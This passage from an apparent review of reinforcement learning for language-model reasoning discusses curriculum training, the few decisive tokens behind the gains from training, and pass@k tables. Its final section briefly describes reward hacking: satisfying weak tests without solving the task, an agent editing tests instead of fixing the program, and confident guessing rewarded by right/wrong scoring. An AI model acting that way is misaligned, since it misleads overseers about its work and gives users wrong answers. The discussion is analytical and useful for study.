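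Whether reinforcement learning can expand a model's abilities without a teacher may depend on how long training lasts and which problems it uses. The longest run in the table above had 450 steps with 1,024 answers each, less than a tenth of the answers R1-Zero generated. Falling pass@256 scores in a run that short don't show what would happen in a much longer one. Yue and colleagues left open whether a model trained for much longer could overtake its base model, and Liu and colleagues argued in *ProRL* that it could.

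*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that a model learns nothing from problems it fails on every attempt, even though those are the problems for which it most needs new methods. Longer training alone might not remove this obstacle, but the paper argues that a curriculum, which controls the order and difficulty of the problems, can help. This is plausible because a model that has learned to solve an easier version of a problem may occasionally solve the harder one, and training can then build on those successes.

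### A few decisive tokens

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, examined where in an answer the gain from reinforcement learning appears. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 base model on mathematics, which raised its accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the base model write answers, but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5% of the gain.

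Like Lin and colleagues, they found that training changes the preferred token in only a few places. But these few tokens nearly doubled both the length and the accuracy of the base model's answers, so a small number of changes is not evidence that the effect is superficial.

Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, reproduced part of the effect, raising its accuracy to 13.2%. The trained model also wrote "Wait" far more often than the base model, usually before reconsidering a step. But when Zhang and colleagues inserted "Wait" according to a fixed rule, accuracy fell to 4.5%. They suggest that training may improve a model's ability to detect when its reasoning has gone wrong. Base models can already reconsider a step, but they may not do it at the right moment.

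Favouring the base model's most probable answers did not help on AIME. This counts against the simplest version of the first view, that reinforcement learning only makes a model give its most probable answer more often. A checked reward favours correct answers, including ones the base model rarely gives.

The table compares the models over many attempts. "Combined" means the base model with the trained model's choices wherever the two disagreed.

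| Model | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@128 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, base | 10.3 | 31.0 | 52.5 | 61.6 |
| 4 billion, trained | 19.8 | 39.4 | 57.1 | 61.4 |
| 4 billion, combined | 19.0 | 41.7 | 61.0 | 67.5 |
| 8 billion parameters, base | 19.8 | 38.6 | 58.1 | 68.3 |
| 8 billion, trained | 28.3 | 50.1 | 60.6 | 66.8 |
| 8 billion, combined | 27.2 | 51.7 | 64.2 | 72.5 |

The base models again caught up with the trained ones by 256 attempts. But the combination was nearly as accurate as the trained model on one attempt and solved more problems than it did over many attempts, because the combination kept some of the variety that the trained models had lost. Improving accuracy on one attempt therefore need not reduce coverage at large k.

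Zhang and colleagues do not claim that reinforcement learning created new lines of reasoning. The combination's 5.9-point lead over the smaller base model could also be due to chance. Their results fit a middle position, in which the base model can carry out most steps of a solution but needs training to choose well where the solution could go wrong.

These experiments used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they cannot show how much the far longer training of the largest models has added.

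### Errors that checked answers leave or encourage

Like the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else encourages guessing. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini answered almost every SimpleQA question and was usually wrong. OpenAI has not shown that its rewards caused this, but better reasoning did not prevent it. Reasoning cannot recover a fact that the model never learned, and R1 got only about 30% of SimpleQA right despite its high mathematics scores.

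A model can also satisfy a check without doing the task, as happened when Wen and colleagues checked programs with only the two easiest tests. An agent that can edit files could change the test instead of the program. DeepSeek tried to make it harder for incorrect programs to pass its programming tests by accident. It had a model write candidate tests, threw out those that rejected correct programs, and kept a selection that caught incorrect ones. An incorrect program can still pass if none of those tests exposes its error.

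Checks of the final answer also don't assess the reasoning behind it. Lightman and colleagues pointed out that such a check fully rewards faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. R1-Zero's mixing of languages in its reasoning is a milder example, since its reward did not penalise it. DeepSeek later added a reward for staying in one language, which made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance.

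Many tasks have no check that is both quick and reliable. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of R1's training data because their correctness was hard to determine, and did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because the tests took too long to run. For tasks such as writing, where it had no dependable reward, it used examples made with human help and limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps.
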